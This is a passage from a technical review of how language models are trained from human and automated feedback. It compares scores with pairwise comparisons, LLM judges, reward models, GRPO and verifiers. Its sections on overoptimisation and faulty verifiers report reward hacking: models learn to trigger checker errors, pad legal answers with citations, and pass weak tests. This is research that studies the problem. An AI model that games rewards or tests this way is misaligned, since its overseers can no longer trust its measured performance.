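| Y | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Z | 5 | not rated | 7 | 7 |

The averages put the answers in exactly the wrong order. Yet the strict rater correctly places X above Y, and the generous rater correctly places Y above Z. If $q$ is the quality of an answer and $b$ is a rater's offset, then

$$(q_X + b) - (q_Y + b) = q_X - q_Y$$

so the offset disappears from any comparison that one rater makes. If both raters had scored all three answers, the offsets would have moved every average by the same amount and done no harm. The damage comes from splitting the work.

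Subtracting each rater's own average restores the right order here, but it halves the gaps between the answers because the strict rater happened to see better ones. Subtraction also can't remove drift. If a rater becomes more lenient during the day, the offset changes from one answer to the next, whereas a rater judging two answers side by side applies the same standard to both. Comparisons don't remove differences in taste, though, because a rater who likes long answers will prefer them in either format.

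### How much noise is too much?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the errors people make when scoring items and when comparing them. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 participants in each. Some participants gave every item a number, while others saw the same items in pairs and chose the larger or better one. To make the error rates comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error.

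| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
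| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so those two rows show how often participants disagreed with each other. Comparing was more accurate and faster in every task, although participants may have saved some of that time by making one choice per pair instead of giving two numbers. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out the gain in accuracy, because people evidently don't compare two distances by estimating both and subtracting.

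A more accurate label can still be less useful, since a comparison carries at most one bit. To weigh the two effects, Shah and colleagues assume that a score equals the true quality plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. A comparison shows the sign of the difference in quality plus noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$. With $n$ labels spread evenly over $d$ items, the best achievable squared error per item in the worst case is

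$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \;\text{ for scores, and between }\; 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\text{ and }\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\text{ for comparisons.}$$

The factor $\kappa$ depends on how widely the qualities are spread relative to the comparison noise, and it is never more than 1/4. Comparisons are therefore certain to beat scores only if $\sigma_c^2$ is more than 80 times $\sigma_o^2$, and the ratio must often be much higher. The two bounds for comparisons are very far apart, so the real threshold may be much lower. More practically, both errors depend on $n$ and $d$ in the same way, so a larger budget doesn't change which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion with a later version of the analysis.

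The data are consistent with this explanation. The researchers repeatedly drew five participants from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. Estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, scores gave very slightly lower squared error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

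Bias in ratings can do more lasting damage than noise. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that picks one action in each situation, much as a model picks one answer to a prompt. Raters may distort the true reward in any way that keeps the order right on average. In the paper's example, an answer worth $r$ on a scale from 0 to 1 gets an average rating of $r^2$. Answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get 0.01 and 0.04, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03 and takes more labels to detect. With $n$ labels, the reward lost by acting on such ratings falls only as $n^{-1/4}$ in the worst case, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for unbiased comparisons. Halving the loss therefore takes 16 times as many ratings, but four times as many comparisons. If the data cover some actions thinly, a standard cautious algorithm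 given only the variance of the noise may never settle on the best action.

That comparison assumes that only the ratings are biased. Ji and colleagues also analysed a choice between two actions in which the same distortion affects both formats. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the rating noise, the numbers of labels needed satisfy

$$\frac{n_{\text{ratings}}}{n_{\text{comparisons}}} < \frac{\sigma^2}{4}$$

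so ratings need fewer labels unless their noise has a standard deviation above 2, which is twice the length of the whole scale. The advantage of comparisons therefore comes from people being less biased when they compare. Ji and colleagues infer that people are, because comparisons have worked so well in practice. The crowdsourcing results are more direct evidence, though none of those tasks involved judging a chatbot's answers.

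### Trade-offs between prompts

The model used by Shah and colleagues can place all items on one scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Preference datasets for language models compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects one prompt to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that this makes it impossible to guarantee choosing the best model.

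Their proof uses only two models and two prompts. Say model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B writes the better poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and another cares more about the poem, but they agree on which answer is better in each case, so their comparison labels are identical. Any training method that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both. One developer gets the wrong model, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

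Choice rates can fail to show the strength of a preference, despite the standard reply that they reveal it, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, and a correctly spelled sentence over a misspelled one, so the model would treat the two improvements as almost equally important. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, which gives no choice rate at all.

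A similar problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, describes a safe action whose reward is always 0 and a risky one whose reward is 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins nine comparisons out of ten, so training on comparisons favours it, but its average reward is −1.1. Using scores doesn't automatically prevent this. GRPO, which uses scores but divides them by each group's standard deviation, also chose the risky action in all 20 of Yu's runs.

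To record how much an improvement matters, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 such amounts for pairs of chatbot answers. The labellers thought that naming an amount added about 6% to 10% to the time per pair. Nobody actually paid, and stated amounts can differ from what people would really spend. The training method, called CDPO, replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. If $w$ is the amount for replacing answer $y$ with $y'$, and $g_\theta$ is again the rise in an answer's log-probability since the reference model, the loss is

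$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y') - g_\theta(y)\,] - w\big)^2\Big]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, while this loss is lowest when the gap equals $w/\beta$. In principle, that could also limit the kind of overshoot that led a model to put a heading on nearly every word.

In a small test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. CDPO favoured the model the labellers preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In a larger test, a reward model, rather than people, supplied the exact strength of each preference, and CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. This is a best case for intensity labels, because they contained no human error.

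The results with real labels are weaker. On held-out pairs, CDPO picked the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%, both barely better than chance. When the researchers weighted each pair by the stated price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. CDPO did better than DPO on differences of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) but worse on style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO's win rate was 5.9% and DPO's was 3.8%. The proof shows that plain comparisons leave out something a developer may need, but it's less clear how much stated prices improve training in practice.

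### Graded comparisons

The payment question is a graded comparison, in which the labeller sees both answers and says how much better one is. This keeps the main advantage of comparing. In the example with two raters, both would say that X is one point better than Y, and Y one point better than Z, whatever their offsets.

The size of each rater's unit doesn't cancel. If one rater would pay 2 dollars for an improvement and another would pay 10 for the same one, the second rater counts five times as much in training. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which works well if everyone sees a similar mix of pairs.

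A simpler scale might use "slightly better" and "much better". It is quicker to explain, but its steps have no fixed size, so the labels don't establish how many slight improvements are worth one large one. No graded comparison shows whether either answer is good enough to use.

### Six kinds of feedback on simulated tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated control tasks, including walking robots and driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of a given attempt, scores for a whole group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. For each kind, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback and then trained an agent on that reward.

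Group scores and group comparisons usually led to the strongest agents, but demonstrations did best on a swimming task, so comparisons were not generally the best. Adding noise reduced agreement with the true reward more for reward models trained on ratings or ordinary comparisons than for those trained on group scores. That agreement was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. On a humanoid walking task, the reward learned from demonstrations matched the true one badly, yet the agent came close to expert performance.

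A program generated all of this feedback from the known reward. The simulated raters made random errors but had no personal offsets or drift, which removes the main reason for distrusting ratings. The group scores were averages of the true reward, which a person would find hard to supply. Still, the study shows that comparisons have no built-in advantage without human inconsistency, at least on tasks like these.

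### Language models as judges

Language models now provide much of the feedback in fine-tuning, either by scoring a single answer or by choosing between two. Their scores tend to be coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time. When it compared the answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of cases.

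The judge could detect a difference between many of the answers it had scored equally. Among 3,662 pairs with equal scores but different reference ratings, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate. Overall, choosing by score captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, while choosing by comparison captured 61%. The sample included 500 very easy pairs, which inflated these figures. Landesberg also notes that comparisons didn't always help when the judge had to choose among four answers on a limited budget.

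The tendency of comparisons to find a difference is also a weakness. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. With four open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges, the rewritten answer then won about 35% of direct comparisons, but scored higher than the other answer only about 9% of the time. When two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties.

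Scores may seem robust partly because they are coarse, since a scale that misses real differences will also miss irrelevant ones. But coarseness doesn't explain all of the robustness. Tripathi and colleagues also took answers that broke one or two of three instructions and made them assertive. The judges' accuracy in comparisons fell sharply, while their scores still identified the better answer about as often as before.

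The advantage of comparing over scoring varies widely. Yu asked two Gemini models to judge written descriptions of simulated moon landings, and they were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing than when scoring. The stronger model compared more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, because it gave so many landings the same mark. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports differences of about zero to four points for the same judge on personalised ratings of news items. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the advantage disappeared after recalibration. That suggests the scoring judge ranked papers about as well as the comparing judge, and mainly erred by giving scores that were too high or too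 low overall.

Model judges also contradict themselves. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each comparison 50 times with two older OpenAI models, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that comparison. One of the models favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The test was hard by design, because the answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such inconsistency comes mostly from close pairs, where a mistake matters little, and that it predicts a judge's ranking accuracy only weakly.

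Yu's simulations support this for training as well. With correct labels, an agent on the landing task reached a return of 262. When about a quarter of the labels were wrong, the return depended on which ones. Errors on close pairs lowered it to 258, and a bias towards the first item, with the order randomised, lowered it to 250. Errors spread evenly over all pairs cut it to 70. Biases towards flattery and assertiveness are more dangerous than a bias towards position, because the model can learn to write flattering or assertive answers but can't control where its answer appears.

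### When to ask for which

Comparisons are better than scores when many people share the labelling, when their standards differ or drift, and when training only needs to know which answers to a prompt are better. They also work well for small differences between answers that a coarse scale would miss. If a model is the judge, it's worth randomising the order of the answers and checking whether a change of tone alone can reverse the verdict.

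Scores are preferable when the criteria are explicit, such as whether an answer follows each formatting instruction, and when the absolute level matters, as when deciding whether any answer is fit to use. They also require fewer judgements for large groups. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that scoring $G$ answers takes $G$ judgements, while comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$. For a GRPO group of 64, that is 64 judgements against 2,016. Asking the judge to rank the whole group at once avoids most of the extra work, and in Yu's test it was about as accurate as comparing pairs.

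Scores and comparisons both fail if nearly every label is the same. *QUEST* (2026) first had a judge score its research agents' reports against a rubric, and about half received close to full marks. It then compared each report with one from a stronger model, and the agent's report lost almost every time. Comparing the agent's reports with each other would have given more varied labels.

When some improvements matter far more than others, a graded comparison is a reasonable compromise, provided the labellers' grades can be put on a common scale. If the choice is still unclear, Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the errors. This small test is a better guide than the general results, because the advantage of comparing ranged from almost nothing to 29 percentage points across their seven tasks.

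## What does scoring or checking the model's own attempts add?

Preference data can train a model directly, as in DPO, or it can train a reward model that then scores the model's fresh attempts. The second route usually produces better models, although in theory it should have no advantage. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about people's preferences. The fresh attempts add no human judgements either, because the reward model labels them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why the second route does better in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

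### Why the detour should not help

Any policy is also a scoring rule, since one can score an answer by its log-probability:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Direct fitting chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ whose scores best explain the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, which amounts to DPO without a reference model. The two-stage route first fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the same comparisons. It then finds the policy with the highest sum of expected reward and entropy $H(\pi)$, which is larger when the policy's answers vary more. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the scoring rules $r_\pi$ and no others, and both stages find the true optimum. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes then end in the same place:

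$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi)$$

The policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r(x,y))$. The best-fitting reward is the log-probability under $\hat\pi$, so this policy is $\hat\pi$ itself. A similar theorem shows that, with a reference model, the two-stage method gives the same result as DPO.

In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues used both to train Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise text, with the same comparisons, starting checkpoint and optimiser (DPO). In the two-stage route, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The two-stage models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 points higher, whatever share of the comparisons was used. Even a model already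 trained with DPO improved with further training on its own new summaries, ranked by a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

### Judging can be easier to learn than writing

Several explanations for the gap between the two-stage route and DPO did not hold up. Both routes took the same number of gradient steps and used the same penalty for drifting, so the gap can't come from extra training or a better penalty. If redundant samples made optimisation easier, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. Another possible explanation is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. When all the comparisons came from a single model, the two-stage route did only about as well as DPO from the same starting checkpoint, but a further round with the reward model still improved a model that had already been through DPO.

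Reward models generalised better to unfamiliar answers, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, despite starting from the same checkpoint and learning from the same data. Better generalisation therefore doesn't fully explain their advantage.

The explanation that survived is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is easier to learn than producing one. A rule for recognising a good summary may be fairly simple even if writing one is hard. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from less data, so the reward model finds a simple rule first, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple rule. Direct fitting searches all policies. DPO can't take the same shortcut, because a policy's score for a token $a$ after a prefix $s$ has to reflect every way the answer could continue:

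$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } (s,a)} \exp\big(r(y)\big)$$

This can be complicated even when $r$ is simple. The data processing inequality still holds, so the reward model adds no information about people's preferences. It only makes better use of a limited number of comparisons, and this advantage should disappear with unlimited data.

Some of the evidence supports this directly. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the two-stage route would lose its advantage where judging is no easier than writing. When they limited summaries to two words, the two-stage route gained about one point at most. They then replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A judge needs the reference text to apply ROUGE-L, and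 anyone who has that text could copy it. The two-stage route gained nothing in this test, although a further pass of ordinary DPO still helped slightly.

The results of both tests have other possible explanations. A two-word summary leaves little room for improvement, and a reward model that can't see the reference summary may be bad at ranking answers by their word overlap with it. The experiments also cover only summarisation. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

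### GRPO against copying the successes

Developers with a verifier don't need a reward model, but they still have to decide how to train on its results. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model to imitate the attempts that pass. GRPO also pushes the model away from those that fail. It gets no signal from prompts whose attempts all pass or all fail, so its advantage over RFT might come only from concentrating on prompts with mixed results. If so, RFT should do as well when trained on the same prompts.

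Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and registered the hypotheses and predictions before training. Each problem lists operations to perform on a range of whole numbers. In one, the model has to take the numbers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse their digits and give the lower of the two middle values, which is 652. The training prompts came in three sets: 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. The curated prompts are the ones likely to give GRPO a signal.

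GRPO sampled 19,200 attempts over 300 steps. RFT drew 192 attempts per prompt from the base model at the start, for a total of 19,200 on each set of 100 prompts and 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine settings for RFT on each set of prompts and only one for GRPO, so that poor tuning of RFT couldn't explain a GRPO win. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the untrained model and the two controls, which had one run each. Greedy accuracy is the score when the model always outputs its most probable next token.

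| Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy per sampled attempt | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy prompts | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated prompts | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT in three rounds, curated prompts | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
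| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO with random rewards, mixed prompts | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |
| GRPO rewarding format only, mixed prompts | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

On the curated prompts, GRPO's greedy accuracy was 77.8%, against 66.9% for RFT. Chaudhry had predicted that curation would give RFT most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT did slightly worse on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. GRPO led by a similar margin on the other two sets, where both methods had the same number of attempts, although Chaudhry added those comparisons after seeing the test results.

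The gains were mostly on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of them, the RFT models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. Pass@64 did not rise under any method, so GRPO seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, rather than able to solve new ones.

GRPO's lead over RFT on the test set is fairly robust. GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the token limit, which counted as failure. GRPO would still lead by 7.8 points on the curated prompts if every cut-off RFT answer were counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong. On longer problems, with a wider range of numbers and more steps, the limit cut off so many answers that Chaudhry drew no conclusion.

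GRPO keeps sampling from the model as it improves, which is one way it differs from RFT. To estimate how much this matters, Chaudhry ran RFT in three rounds, drawing new attempts from the latest model each time. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The estimate is rough because the three-round version also trained for more steps, and rerunning an evaluation on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

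The experiment used one synthetic task, one base model and at most 100 prompts, and trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. This version of RFT was worse, but other methods of imitating successes might not be. Chaudhry notes that Xiong et al. (2025) found such a method competitive with GRPO when it drew new attempts at every iteration and had about 860,000 prompts to choose from.

### What failed attempts contribute

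A short calculation helps to reconcile these results. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Rewarding successes with 1 and failures with 0 has the same average effect as rewarding successes with 0 and failures with −1. With unlimited fresh samples, a model could learn equally well from successes alone or failures alone. This may be why imitating successes can compete with GRPO when the samples are always fresh. This equivalence isn't guaranteed for RFT from a single draw, because after the first update the stored answers no longer come from the current model.

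Real training uses only a few samples, so reinforcing correct attempts and penalising wrong ones have different effects. Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a problem, but the correct attempts in a group of eight all use the first. Reinforcing them takes probability from everything else, including the second way. Penalising a wrong attempt frees some probability, which goes to the alternatives roughly in proportion to what they already have, so the second way gains too.

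*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested training on successes and training on failures separately. According to Chaudhry's summary, training on successes alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger $k$, while training on failures alone often matched GRPO. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also attributes the variety preserved by training on failures to the way it shifts probability from wrong answers to the model's other answers. But a failure only shows the model what to avoid. If the model is nearly always wrong, most of that probability will go to other wrong answers.

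GRPO also gives more weight than RFT to successes on hard prompts. RFT counts each accepted answer equally, so most of its training data comes from prompts the model already solves. In Chaudhry's mixed set, a third of the prompts were hard, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers. GRPO gives a lone success among eight attempts seven times the advantage that each success gets when seven of the eight pass. This weighting probably explains part of GRPO's lead on hard problems. Limiting the number of accepted answers per prompt might give RFT some of the same benefit, but Chaudhry didn't test it.

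### How far a learned score can be pushed

A learned reward model has a weakness that grows with training, called overoptimisation. As the model finds answers with ever higher scores, it moves away from the kind of answers people labelled, and the scores become less reliable. The standard measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and a language model then trained against the smaller ones. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

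$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, beyond which choosing from more answers makes the choice worse. The researchers settled on this formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

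Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods.

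Not every error in a score causes a decline. A constant offset does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Suppose instead that the score equals the true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings an average of

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. The improvement is smaller than it looks but never negative. For quality to fall, the errors have to favour answers that optimisation can find. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal phrases. The reward it trained on kept rising, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points.

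More labels help surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider answers whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$ can improve average quality by no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

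The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ normally distributed values exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by 38%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. The theory unrealistically treats the qualities of different answers as unrelated, but its predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments also used a large reward model in place of people.

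*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly updating the reward model during training slows overoptimisation, but each update helps less than the last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model trained only on an expert model's scores became overoptimised within 200 steps after every update. A reward model trained on both the scores and the expert's written feedback took longer to become overoptimised.

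A learned score is therefore safest for choosing among a few answers, or for a short training run that ends when results on an independent test stop improving. A long run needs a signal that stays accurate on answers unlike any that people have labelled. If a program can check whether answers are correct, it is a better choice than a learned score.

### When the verifier is too weak

Verifiers make mistakes as well. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$. If $r^*$ is the correct verdict (0 or 1), the average reward is

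$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the first term and leaves the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With 10% errors of each kind, $J$ is 0.8, and the main effect is slower training. When $J = 0$, the verdicts give no information about which answers are right, and when $J$ is negative, wrong answers get higher rewards on average.

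Models can tolerate a lot of random error in the verdicts. In one experiment in the review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. Wrong reference answers do more harm when they match mistakes the model already makes. When all the reference answers came from the model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by an average of 9.8 points on five mathematics benchmarks.

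A checker's worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained on arithmetic with a correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy was 64.3% when the checker also accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", and 0.6% when it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". When the "python" error occurred only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a correct checker. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide, because a model that finds a reliable trigger can make a rare error common.

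Checking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to end correctly. *ContextRL* (2026) used a second model to look for such cases while training a model on images and text. The second model judged that about 20,600 of 230,000 attempts (8.9%) reached the right answer through mistaken reasoning, or roughly 15% of the attempts a plain answer check would have accepted. It probably made some mistakes. Step labels can remove some of these rewards.

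Test suites with too few tests create a similar problem for code. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of programs that a larger test suite rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, so the model hadn't learned to exploit the tests. The risk may be higher for larger software tasks. An automated attacker found repairs that passed the tests but were known to be wrong for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real programs.

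Checkers of mathematical answers more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. They may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Such rejections slow training and can lower the final score, but wrong acceptances do more damage at the same $J$.

A second verifier can correct some of these errors, though it may not improve training much. One small model that rechecked only the answers a rule rejected raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Another verifier was far more accurate than the standard checker but improved the trained model by just 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

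### Tasks without an exact check

Medical advice and essays have no single correct answer, so developers often have a judge apply a rubric to each attempt. This can fail even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly, because the rubric may omit something important. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on medical questions, a weak judge became less reliable as training went on. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

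The rubric's quality therefore matters. In another study in the review, a model trained with rubrics written with access to reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. A judge's benchmark accuracy is a weaker guide to how well the trained model will perform. One judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test, but training with it produced better models.

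A much stricter check is possible for mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, because a computer can verify every step. But Lean only certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that could not be proved. In one system that translated answers into Lean and then tried to prove them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. Even an imperfect check can be useful. When developers used the model's most common answer as the label and screened it with Lean, three models did about as well as they did with the true answers. In one case, the average over nine benchmarks was 35.4%, against 35.6% with the true answers.

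If people have written good answers but nobody can write a checker, the reference answer itself can supply a reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, have the model write its reasoning $z$ and then measure how probable this makes the reference answer $a^*$:

$$R(z) = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The logarithm matters for long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Raising each token's probability to 0.55 still leaves the answer's probability too small to train on, but it raises the log-probability by about 19, which is a clear signal.

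On mathematics problems with short answers, this reward matched or slightly beat ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. On long answers, it did only about as well as SFT on the same references, and the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Methods to keep the reasoning longer made the results worse. The reward works without a verifier, but it has yet to show an advantage over SFT on tasks where no verifier exists. The target is also the reference's wording, so a correct answer in different words may get little credit.

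### When random rewards help

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

One explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorisation in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. Prompt format may explain part of the gain too. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the Qwen base model scored much lower with its official chat template, and reinforcement learning mostly restored the score it had without the template.

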